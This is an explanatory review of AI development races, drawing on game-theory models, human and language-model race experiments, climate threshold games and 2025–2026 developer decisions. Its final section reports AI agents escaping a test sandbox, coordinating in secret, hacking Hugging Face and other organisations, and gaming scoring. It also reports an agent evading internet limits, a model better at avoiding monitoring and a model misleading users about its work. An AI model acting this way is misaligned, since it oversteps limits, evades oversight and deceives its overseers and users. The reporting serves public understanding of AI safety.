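- **The contest, 7.5%.** A head start improves a lab's chance of taking a commercial prize from its rivals. Each month multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year multiplies them by about 2.5.

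If one rule bound all three labs, only discounting would remain, because the prize would go to one of them whatever their common speed. They would then accept a month's delay for a reduction of just 0.25%. Gan calculates what the labs would do without each motive:

| Motives at work | Computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 50% | 75% |
| Discounting and the contest | 3.1% | 33% |
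| Discounting and harm to others | 0.33% | 12% |
| Discounting only (a common rule) | 0.06% | 6% |

Either of the two competitive motives alone supports only a little research, but their effects multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the damage weighs its chance of the prize against only the remaining third. How much each motive contributes to the gap in risk between the race and the common rule therefore depends on which one Gan removes first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of that gap and removing it second closes 39%, for an average of 65%.

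These figures depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed. If it is 25%, the hurdle falls to 1.7% a month and the contest's average share of the gap falls to 44%, so harm to others accounts for more of the gap than the contest does.

Gan estimated the strength of the contest indirectly. He assumed that racing labs spend half of their computing on capability research, calculated how strong their motives must be to produce that choice, and attributed to the contest whatever the other two motives could not explain. If real labs hurry for another reason, such as their executives' pride or a belief that the danger is slight, the estimate for the contest includes the effect of that reason too. The model also leaves out revenue earned along the way, which helps to explain why the ideal common rule nearly stops research and stretches the timeline from 18 months to 69, a delay few investors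 would accept. A common rule that delayed the labs by at most a year would reduce the risk from 75% to 47%.

Gan's other results concern possible remedies:

- **Fewer labs.** With two labs instead of three, the chance of catastrophe falls to 53%. With four, it rises to 81%.
- **One careful lab.** If one of the three slows to the ideal pace alone, its rivals reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of their computing. The risk falls to 57%, about a quarter of the improvement that a common rule would bring.
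- **More safety work.** If every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25% of its computing, the labs respond by racing faster. The risk falls only to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also governed their speed. On this reasoning, the voluntary White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race because it sets no limit on speed.

He also considers labs that publish every capability finding immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's progress would make the whole industry more capable and more dangerous, so they would slow to the common rule's pace. This is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues, whose teams take no precautions at all when their capabilities are equal and public, because those teams can still pull ahead by skimping on safety. Complete and immediate publication would remove that advantage by sharing every gain with rivals. Real publication is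 slower and less complete, and it also helps foreign rivals.

Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Gan and their co-authors describe the race in different ways, but all find that more competitors usually mean more danger. They agree less about how rivals respond to restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution, while in Gan's model they may slow down or speed up, depending on the size of the prize. The labs in Gan's model also choose one research share and keep to it, whereas the two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* can adjust as they go, and under some conditions they pace themselves.

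### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested people in a simple race. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the study. Each played a company competing against one other participant, and received £2 plus a bonus of up to £5 depending on the results.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so players never knew which round would be the last. When it ended, the player with more steps won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each.

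A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A player in the 90% group who always chose Unsafe had a 90% chance of losing everything after a win. The loser faced no setback and kept the earnings from each round.

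In a nine-round race in the 90% group, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect fewer than 7. But a player who chose Unsafe just once against a rival who always chose Safe would win outright with only a 10% chance of a setback, and could expect about 99 units. The runner-up in Armstrong and colleagues' model faces the same temptation, since a small cut in safety is enough to overtake a careful rival.

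Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they were not. The researchers also expected people's appetite for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict Unsafe play, but it did not. They added the 10% group after seeing how the first two groups behaved, and its players took significantly more risks.

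The main findings are exploratory, meaning that the researchers looked for patterns after seeing the data. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the paper's main analysis, the odds were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the version. However, the effect was weaker and less certain in the analysis that the researchers had planned in advance (*p* = 0.057, just above the usual threshold of 0.05). This planned analysis accounts for some pairs playing Unsafe more than others throughout, so part of the apparent copying may come from such pairs.

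The evidence is even weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind makes people take risks, though the claim may well be true. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step of lead reduced a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis accounts for players' first choices (*p* = 0.048) and not significant without that adjustment (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their rival chose Safe, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction.

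Fernández Domingos and Han also built a model in which successful strategies spread through a population. At a maximum risk of 10%, players who always choose Unsafe do best. At 60%, the winning strategy is to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival, and at 90% it is to start with Safe and then copy. When success strongly influences which strategies spread, the model predicts that Unsafe play will fall from about 98% in the 60% group to 2% in the 90% group, but real players showed no fall between those groups. The model fits them better when success hardly influences which strategies spread and players often switch at random, so it describes their behaviour only loosely.

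### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared how seven language models and the human participants played the same two-player race. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%. Google's three Gemini models chose it 73% to 83% of the time.

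Players with similar averages can still play very differently. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of moves into eleven common patterns. People showed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races followed three, all mostly Safe. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%, which is close to the theoretically recommended strategy and unlike what people did. The rival's last move was the best predictor of people's next move, but it was a weak predictor of GPT-5-nano's, which depended more on who was ahead.

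The models also followed the prompt's suggestions. Pham and colleagues told some models that they represented an executive with a given attitude to risk. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' measured attitude to risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

Two further tests raise doubts about what such play means. Pham and colleagues first questioned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model outside the group of seven, about the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. A model can therefore make sensible-looking moves without following the race, though the researchers did not report the same test for the seven. In a second test, with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe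 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so its play did not become steadily riskier as rivals joined. But adding players also changed the payoffs, so this is a poor test of the theory that more competitors mean more danger.

Forecasts of an AI race made with language models in place of people would depend heavily on the choice of model and the wording of the prompt.

### From players to companies

In the experiment with people, participants chose Unsafe more than half the time, even when they could lose everything they had won by doing so. They had no history with their rivals, and their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. A company can therefore cut safety without having reckless leaders, and replacing its chief executive with a more cautious person might change less than one would hope.

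The game leaves out much of what matters in the real case. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment did not test concern about harming others, the motive that Gan finds more important when the danger is lower. Players saw their rival's exact progress and last move, while companies often have to guess. Players also could not talk, sign an agreement, merge or complain to a regulator, and had no reputation to protect. Choices made in a 20-minute game for a bonus of a few pounds are a weak guide to decisions that executives, boards and lawyers make over months with billions of dollars at stake. Some of these differences would make companies more careful than the players, and others less careful.

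A more basic gap in the design, which Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge, is that every participant had a rival and a prize to win. Unsafe also paid more than Safe in every round, so some people would probably have chosen it even without a rival. Without a group that played alone, the experiment cannot show how much of the risk-taking came from the race.

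## When does self-interest make rivals hold back?

A disaster that would ruin every company gives each of them a selfish reason to slow down, as long as its rivals slow down too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the World Economic Forum in January 2026 that he thought he would support a pause if he knew every competitor would join it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take the exchange as a sign that each company would prefer to slow down, but only if the others do the same, which is the preference players have in a stag hunt.

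### Five conditions for cooperation

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for companies to cooperate on safety. One is trust, and the other four correspond to the four cells of a game such as the stag hunt. Each suggests a question about a developer today:

| Condition | Question | In the stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | How likely are its rivals to slow down if it does? | *p* |
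| Shared upside | What would it gain if everyone slowed down? | 4 |
| Limited exposure | What would it lose by slowing down alone? | 1 |
| Limited advantage | What would it gain by pressing on while its rivals slowed down? | 3 |
| Shared downside | How bad would it be if nobody slowed down? | 2 |

A company needs less confidence that its rival will be careful, 33% instead of 50%, if the payoff for mutual care rises from 4 to 5 or the payoff for taking advantage of a careful rival falls from 3 to 2. Raising the payoff for being careful alone from 1 to 1.5 has the same effect, as does lowering the payoff for mutual carelessness from 2 to 1.5, though these changes are only half as large.

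The remarks by Hassabis and Amodei suggest that the shared upside of holding back is large but trust is low. Exposure is high, since a month's delay could cost a company like Anthropic hundreds of millions of dollars in lost growth. Pressing on brings the greatest advantage when the leading companies are nearly level, and this also damages trust, because each knows how much the other stands to gain. Companies disagree most about the shared downside, since some fear a catastrophe far more than others do.

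A company or a regulator can use the five conditions to decide which changes to push for, but not to work out how dangerous AI must be before selfish companies slow down, or what happens when companies can watch each other and respond.

### A model of two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a later paper by Fudenberg and Koh, addresses both points. In its model, two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1.

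There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once the leader passes it, a disaster becomes possible, and its hazard rate stays the same or rises as the leader gets further ahead of safety. A disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Pausing does not remove the danger at once, because the leader's existing model remains risky until safety catches up.

A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed, and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does. If both race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both pace, which here means advancing at speed *g* exactly along the threshold, each firm's profit grows at only *g*(α − β), but there is no danger.

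The simplest case has a constant hazard rate λ above the threshold. Suppose two equal firms start on the threshold, each earning a profit of 1 a year, and discount future profits at a rate *r*. Each firm's expected total is then:

- 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)) if both pace forever
- 1/(*r* + λ − (α − β)) if both race forever

The hazard enters the second formula as extra discounting, because a firm that may not survive has less reason to count on later profits. With a net profit growth (α − β) of 0.10 a year, a discount rate of 0.12 and a safety speed of 0.5, the totals are:

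| Hazard rate per year | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 16.7 | 14.3 |
| 0.05 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 0.08 | 10.0 | 14.3 |

Firms that halve their speed give up half of their 10% growth, so joint pacing is worth more than full speed once the hazard exceeds 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster a year. In general, the threshold is (1 − *g*)(α − β), the growth that both firms give up by pacing.

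These totals show that at a hazard of 0.08 both firms would rather pace together than race together, but neither firm can choose for its rival. The totals don't show whether either outcome is an equilibrium.

### Only racing, both, or only pacing

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* divides the possibilities into three regions:

- **Only racing**, if the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β). A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the joint racing payoff, whatever its rival does. No threat can therefore hold it to permanent pacing, which is worth less.
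- **Both possible**, if the hazard is between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. Each firm paces if it expects the other to, and races if it expects the other to race.
- **Only pacing**, if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α. Pacing is still an equilibrium, but racing at all times no longer is.

The upper boundary comes from the case where the leader slows down alone. Its rival keeps racing, so the leader loses growth at the full rate (1 − *g*)α. But the risk depends only on the leader, so slowing down still removes the danger for as long as the leader stays ahead. If the hazard is greater than the lost growth, slowing down is in the leader's interest even if the rival never does.

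Net profit growth therefore does not settle the matter by itself. In the example it is 0.10, but this could come from different values of α and β:

| α | β | Pacing possible from | Racing possible up to | At a hazard of 0.08 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.06 | Only pacing |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | Both possible |

The middle region is (1 − *g*)β wide, so it is wider when one firm's progress does more harm to the other's profits. Strong rivalry can therefore trap two firms in a race that both would prefer to leave.

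Slowing down alone may not be worthwhile, even when the leader would lose little by it. In one case from the middle region, the leader slows to the safety speed until its rival catches up, and then both race. The leader earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. If the rival had been willing to pace after catching up, the same slowdown would have led to permanent safety.

Firms can support pacing with a threat that game theorists call a grim trigger. Both firms pace as long as neither has ever departed from the plan, and both race forever after any departure. If the hazard never exceeds the upper boundary, this works whenever joint pacing beats joint racing. But real companies can misread each other, and one mistake would start a permanent race. Askell and colleagues note that some forgiveness is useful for this reason.

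Cooperation can also be unsafe. In part of the middle region, firms can earn more by taking turns developing beyond the threshold than by pacing. Each firm accepts some danger during the other's turn in return for profit during its own.

Whether rivals pause also depends on how far safety has already fallen behind. Under the paper's pacing strategy, two equal firms slightly above the threshold pause until safety catches up, but firms far above it race. At a hazard of 0.08 in the example, the formulas imply that the firms would wait about three years at most. If safety needed longer, continued risk and lost growth would make racing the better choice for both.

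### What moves the boundaries

Faster progress on safety favours pacing because the firms give up less growth by pacing. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, pacing becomes possible at a hazard of 0.02 instead of 0.05. A higher hazard also favours pacing. Patience favours it too when the hazard increases with the distance above safety, because patient firms care more about the greater danger later in the race. Patience does not move the boundaries if the hazard is constant.

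Racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work advances almost as quickly as firms can develop AI. This can happen if the hazard rises in proportion to how far AI capabilities exceed the safe level.

A company whose profits are growing rapidly needs a much stronger reason to slow down than one whose market has matured. Anthropic's 47% revenue growth in the third quarter of 2026 equals a continuous rate of about 1.54 a year. If joint racing raised profits at that rate and safety advanced at half speed, pacing would be in firms' interest only if the hazard were at least 0.77 a year, or a 54% chance of disaster within a year. This threshold is too high, because such growth cannot last and does not all come from new capabilities. The model also assumes that firms care only about their own profits. If they cared at all about other people, they would hold back at a lower level of danger.

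### Hidden models

A company develops its models internally before it releases them, so its rivals learn of its progress late. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* adds a fixed lag between a model's development and release. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model earns nothing and creates no risk.

Suppose both firms have been pacing and one secretly starts to race. By the time its rival notices, the cheater has built up a lead equal to the detection lag times (1 − *g*). The rival can then race too, but it cannot close the gap, so the cheater keeps its higher profits until a disaster happens. A longer lag makes cheating more attractive, and above a certain length the threat of a race no longer deters it.

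With α = 0.20, β = 0.10 and the other numbers unchanged, the paper's formula gives these limits:

| Hazard rate per year | Longest lag at which pacing holds |
|---|---|
| 0.051 | 3.4 months |
| 0.055 | 17 months |
| 0.06 | 3 years |
| 0.08 | 11 years |

Secrecy does the most harm when the danger only just justifies pacing. Most of the lags in the table seem long because profits in the example grow slowly. If every rate were ten times as high, the lags would be a tenth as long. At a hazard of 0.55, pacing would then fail if companies could hide a model for more than about seven and a half weeks.

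Whatever the lag, pacing fails below the lower boundary and can survive at or above the upper one. Openness makes pacing possible, so firms can gain by committing to reveal their internal progress, for example to an embedded evaluator. Openness doesn't guarantee pacing, though, because racing is also an equilibrium at every lag.

### Why information can help or harm

Armstrong and colleagues reached a seemingly opposite conclusion, that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. The two results differ mainly because the players can do different things with the information.

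Teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level only once, so neither the leader nor the runner-up can respond to what the other does. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to do the same once the rival finds out. This threat gives both firms a reason to hold back, but it depends on each finding out quickly when the other speeds up.

Armstrong and colleagues partly acknowledge this, warning in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with trust and make agreements harder to reach.

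Information can also do harm when rivals can respond. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that race at full speed until they choose to stop permanently. The danger comes from developing the technology, so it ends when both have stopped. If each firm sees at once when the other stops, there is a limit to how far they will go. If they find out too slowly, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain.

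Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm fears its rival may be of a type that never stops. The firms can end the race by stopping on the same date, or one can stop first and hope the other follows. Faster news that a rival has stopped helps the firm that goes first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it can undermine a plan to stop together. Each firm is tempted to carry on until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and it loses less by waiting when news arrives faster.

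In the plotted example, the danger is extreme, with a hazard rate of 1 a year if time is measured in years. Suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop at all. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months on average to arrive, the firms can still stop together. If it takes less than about 7 months, one firm can risk stopping first. Between about 7 and 28 months, neither is possible and the firms race until disaster. A modest improvement in monitoring could therefore make matters worse, while a large one would help.

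Which account fits AI depends on how many chances companies have to respond to each other. They train and release models repeatedly, which favours the view that openness helps. But Askell and colleagues point out that very rapid progress would make the contest more like a single choice. If one company could gain a decisive lead by using AI systems to build more capable ones (recursive self-improvement), its rivals might find out too late to respond. Information about a company's progress would therefore be much more useful before that step than after it.

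### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The two firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* know the current level of safety and how fast the danger grows, but real developers know neither. Experiments on climate change suggest that this uncertainty matters a great deal.

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, divided 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. The instructions did not mention the climate. Each student could buy chips for a common pool, up to ten at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid each group member 5 cents, but if the pool fell short of a threshold, every member lost about €15. Before buying, each student made a non-binding proposal for the group's target and a non-binding pledge of how much they would contribute.

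Ten groups played each of four versions:

| Threshold | Loss per student | Groups that avoided the loss | Average chips in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 | 8 | 150.9 |
| 150 | €10 to €20 | 10 | 155.5 |
| 100 to 200 | €15 | 0 | 77.2 |
| 100 to 200 | €10 to €20 | 0 | 79.9 |

Where the table shows a range, a computerised wheel picked a value from it after the students had bought their chips, with every value equally likely. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not reduce cooperation, but uncertainty about the threshold made it collapse, even though the students in those groups proposed higher targets than the others.

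If the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have bought 135 chips, a student who buys 14 instead of 15 saves less than €1 and loses €15. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, an extra chip within that range reduces the chance of the loss by only one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to the buyer. The chip also pays 5 cents back, so the student gains 20 cents from a chip that costs €1, while the group as a whole gains €2. Uncertainty therefore turns a coordination problem, like the stag hunt, into a prisoner's dilemma.

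The same calculation predicts how much uncertainty cooperation can survive. The range must be no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, which is €15/€0.95, or 15.8 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested the prediction with five ranges centred on 150:

| Possible thresholds | Result for ten groups | Students who kept their pledge |
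|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 avoided the loss | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 were certain to avoid it, and the others had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None avoided it, though one group had a 7% chance | 18% |

Cooperation collapsed between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, as predicted. The results in the first and last rows match those from 2012, so they probably come from the same groups and do not replicate the experiment. The sharp change between the second and third rows is new evidence.

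Students who knew the threshold mostly kept their pledges because doing so was in their interest. Students who were uncertain about the threshold used their pledges to encourage others to pay, then paid less than they had pledged. A developer's promise to slow down would also deserve scrutiny if the developer gained by breaking it.

### Can a warning restore cooperation?

These students made one decision and had no chance to react. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (2025), Hurlstone, White and Newell studied a longer game with 240 people in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common account in each of ten rounds. If the account ended below a threshold, every player lost 90% of their remaining money.

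One set of groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was somewhere between $0 and $240, but some received a surprise warning before the sixth round that narrowed the range:

| Information about the threshold | Average total | Groups that contributed at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119.00 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101.40 | 30% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109.40 | 40% |
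| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124.20 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly increased contributions in the second half of the game. The evidence that it helped groups reach $120 is weaker, because with only ten groups in each set, the difference between 70% and 30% could be due to chance (*p* = 0.179). Only 20% of the groups with the narrow warning paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, although that was just $22 per player. Most groups with this warning stayed within the range where they might still lose nearly everything.

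All these players knew the odds, but Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2011), in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, also tested players who did not. In one version, a student who did not know the purpose of the task went to another room and distributed 50 balls over a grid, and the pattern determined the odds of each threshold. Neither the players nor the experimenters knew the pattern during the game. Every group succeeded when the threshold was known. Uncertainty generally reduced success, and contributions were especially low and erratic when even the odds were unknown. Groups did better if their members showed early that they were willing to contribute a fair share.

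That version probably comes closest to AI, for which nobody has reliable odds. But players in all these games can make up for someone else's low contribution by giving more, whereas a careful AI company cannot offset the danger from a careless company in the lead this way. The players were also mostly students with small sums at stake, and they could not punish a broken pledge through courts, regulators or later games.

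### When developers disagree about the risk

None of these experiments gave players different beliefs about the danger, and the two-firm model assumes that both firms know the hazard. Its formulas still suggest that if they disagreed, the less worried company would largely decide how fast both go. Suppose, in the earlier example, one company believes the hazard is 0.08 and the other believes it is 0.04. The second company values joint racing at 16.7 and joint pacing at 14.3, so it will not agree to pace permanently. The first would prefer joint pacing but cannot have it. If α is 0.20, its best reply to a rival that always races is to race as well, despite its fears. If α is 0.12, it would slow down alone while it was ahead, but this would protect nobody once its rival overtook it.

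Askell and colleagues describe how disagreement about the danger can make even cautious companies less willing to wait. A company that sees little danger has less to fear from pressing on while others wait. More cautious companies know this, so they trust it less and expect more harm if it gets ahead.

Groups in the climate experiments still cooperated when they were uncertain how much damage a catastrophe would do. Developers may therefore be able to cooperate without agreeing whether the worst outcome is a ruined industry or human extinction, as long as each thinks it bad enough to avoid. The experiments suggest it matters more that they agree on which capabilities are dangerous and how close current models are to them. A company that thinks its next model is far from dangerous has little reason to hold it back, even if it fears the catastrophe as much as its rivals do.

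Research that narrows this disagreement could help, but narrowing it only slightly may change nothing. In the one-decision games, every group failed to avoid the loss even when the range of possible thresholds was cut from 100 chips to 20. Barrett and Dannenberg add that warnings of a climate threshold may come too late to leave many options, or may be wrong.

Rivals can still hold back when the threshold for disaster is unknown. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would face a constant hazard if disaster struck at an unknown level of capability and the next step was always equally risky, however far they had already gone. Firms in their model can still stop if that step is dangerous enough compared with the profit it brings. For climate change, where each country's extra effort reduces the risk only slightly, Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that fear of catastrophe is not enough and that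 treaties should change the incentives directly, for example by restricting trade with countries that refuse to join.

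## What have developers done when safety and speed conflicted?

When safety and speed conflicted in 2025 and 2026, AI companies had no treaty or binding agreement to rely on. They sometimes gave up weeks or months of sales, but at other times released a powerful model within weeks of a warning.

### Holding back a release

In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the company was about to release, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were rushing to present their own models, and Amodei was closing an investment round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which relays reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The delay was short, but nobody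 could have known in advance how long the tests would take or what they would find.

OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it indefinitely postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and run. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had already delayed the model by a month. He said it needed more safety tests because the company could not take it back once it was out. On the same day, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, a downloadable model that beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on several coding tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. People could therefore get a strong open model that summer without waiting for OpenAI's.

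In April 2026, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model, from general release. The model had found thousands of vulnerabilities in common software, none of which had a fix, according to Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026). Anthropic gave it only to selected companies, which could use it to strengthen their defences. The company did not sell such a model to the general public for about two months, until it released Fable 5 in June with classifiers that diverted risky requests.

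The day after Anthropic's announcement, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that OpenAI was finishing a similar model and would also restrict it to a small group of companies. OpenAI could hardly have made that plan overnight, so the two companies probably reached the same judgement separately.

### Releasing to a rival's timetable

Google's Gemini 3 beat OpenAI's best models on several tests in late 2025, and Altman declared a "code red". In a memo to staff, he promised a new reasoning model the following week and said it outperformed Gemini 3 in internal tests, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI was spending heavily and counting on raising another $100 billion, so it needed to keep investors as well as customers.

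Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* describes the model, GPT-5.2, as a likely response to Gemini 3. Altman also wrote that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, where users compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Models that users like score higher in such rankings, so a safeguard that refuses some of their requests can only lower a model's score. This is clear evidence that a rival influenced the timing, but weak evidence that safety suffered, because neither account mentions a known danger or a shortened test.

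### After the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking ability of several models with weaker safeguards than the versions its customers use. AI agents running on these models escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately found a way to communicate, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

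OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that one of its teams noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission in late May. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, but the people who handled it did not realize the significance of that communication. They fixed the immediate faults, OpenAI resumed testing within days, and the attack followed. OpenAI had not extended its monitoring to these tests. It estimates that the monitoring it had in place by late August would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in.

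The incident, which OpenAI called a "warning shot", led the company to slow some development and spend more computing on monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. OpenAI also put its largest planned training run on hold, though smaller ones continued. Its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing as the activity it covers. That is close to the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first classifiers and far above the 1% of their successor.

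Other companies checked their own records. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and reported on July 30 that Claude had hacked three organisations, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Meta disclosed a similar incident in August. Gemini hacked three companies during a test in May, but Google reported this only in September, and only after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Customers and rivals therefore learned of the danger about four months late.

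After OpenAI paused some training, Anthropic did the same for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, reports that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April and built a tool that stops a test when a model tries to escape. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, and better use of the extra time.

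METR could not establish whether OpenAI's planned repairs were adequate, because the terms of its investigation excluded them. Its investigators spent six days at the company, and OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outside investigators had affected some editorial decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Outsiders had to rely on OpenAI to judge whether the new safeguards would work until events tested them.

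| Date in 2026 | Event at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| August 7 | It concludes that its next model, Astra, may have a "Critical" level of hacking ability |
| August 18 | It reports the two-week pause and the hold on its largest training run |
| September 3 | It releases GPT-6 Astra |
| September 20 | An agent in training gets around limits on its internet access |
| Late September | It pauses training and testing of its most capable models, and releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna |
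| September 28 | It withholds GPT-6.1 Astra |

The clearest case of a developer moving quickly after a warning is OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the company concluded that the model might be dangerous in this way. OpenAI may have judged its new safeguards sufficient, but Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026) reported that the model was also better at avoiding monitoring.

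The September 20 incident did much less damage than the break-in, but it exposed a weakness in the new safeguards. In August, OpenAI had told staff to pause an activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes. This time the training run did not stop automatically as expected. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

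OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after agents probed U.S. government sites, and it abandoned the model involved. It expected to need more pauses as AI developed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that in November OpenAI also described Control Room, a system that tracks the computing jobs its models run internally and lets staff stop them quickly.

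OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and handled complex jobs on its own, but in tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done. It also carried on with tasks without checking, even when using outside services could be risky. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the company hoped to build later models on the same base, so it did not lose all the work. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards* quotes its promise of further models soon.

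The break-in and Astra's hacking ability led OpenAI to pause some training in the summer and spend more on monitoring. But releases did not slow down overall, and three GPT-6 models came out in September alone.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic next delayed training without an accident prompting it. On November 30, 2026, Amodei explained that the company had postponed pretraining, the first stage of building a model, from November to January. It would wait at least six weeks, and longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. Anthropic had also put off full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. The delay freed staff for security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in the company's systems, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*.

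Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* also cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, six weeks would bring about as much progress on these tasks as twelve weeks did in 2025.

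Based on Anthropic's third-quarter figures, a six-week delay would cost very roughly $320 million to $1.1 billion in lost growth, mostly in 2027, when the finished model would come to market late. The true loss is probably smaller, because smaller-scale research continued in the meantime and makes up for part of the delay.

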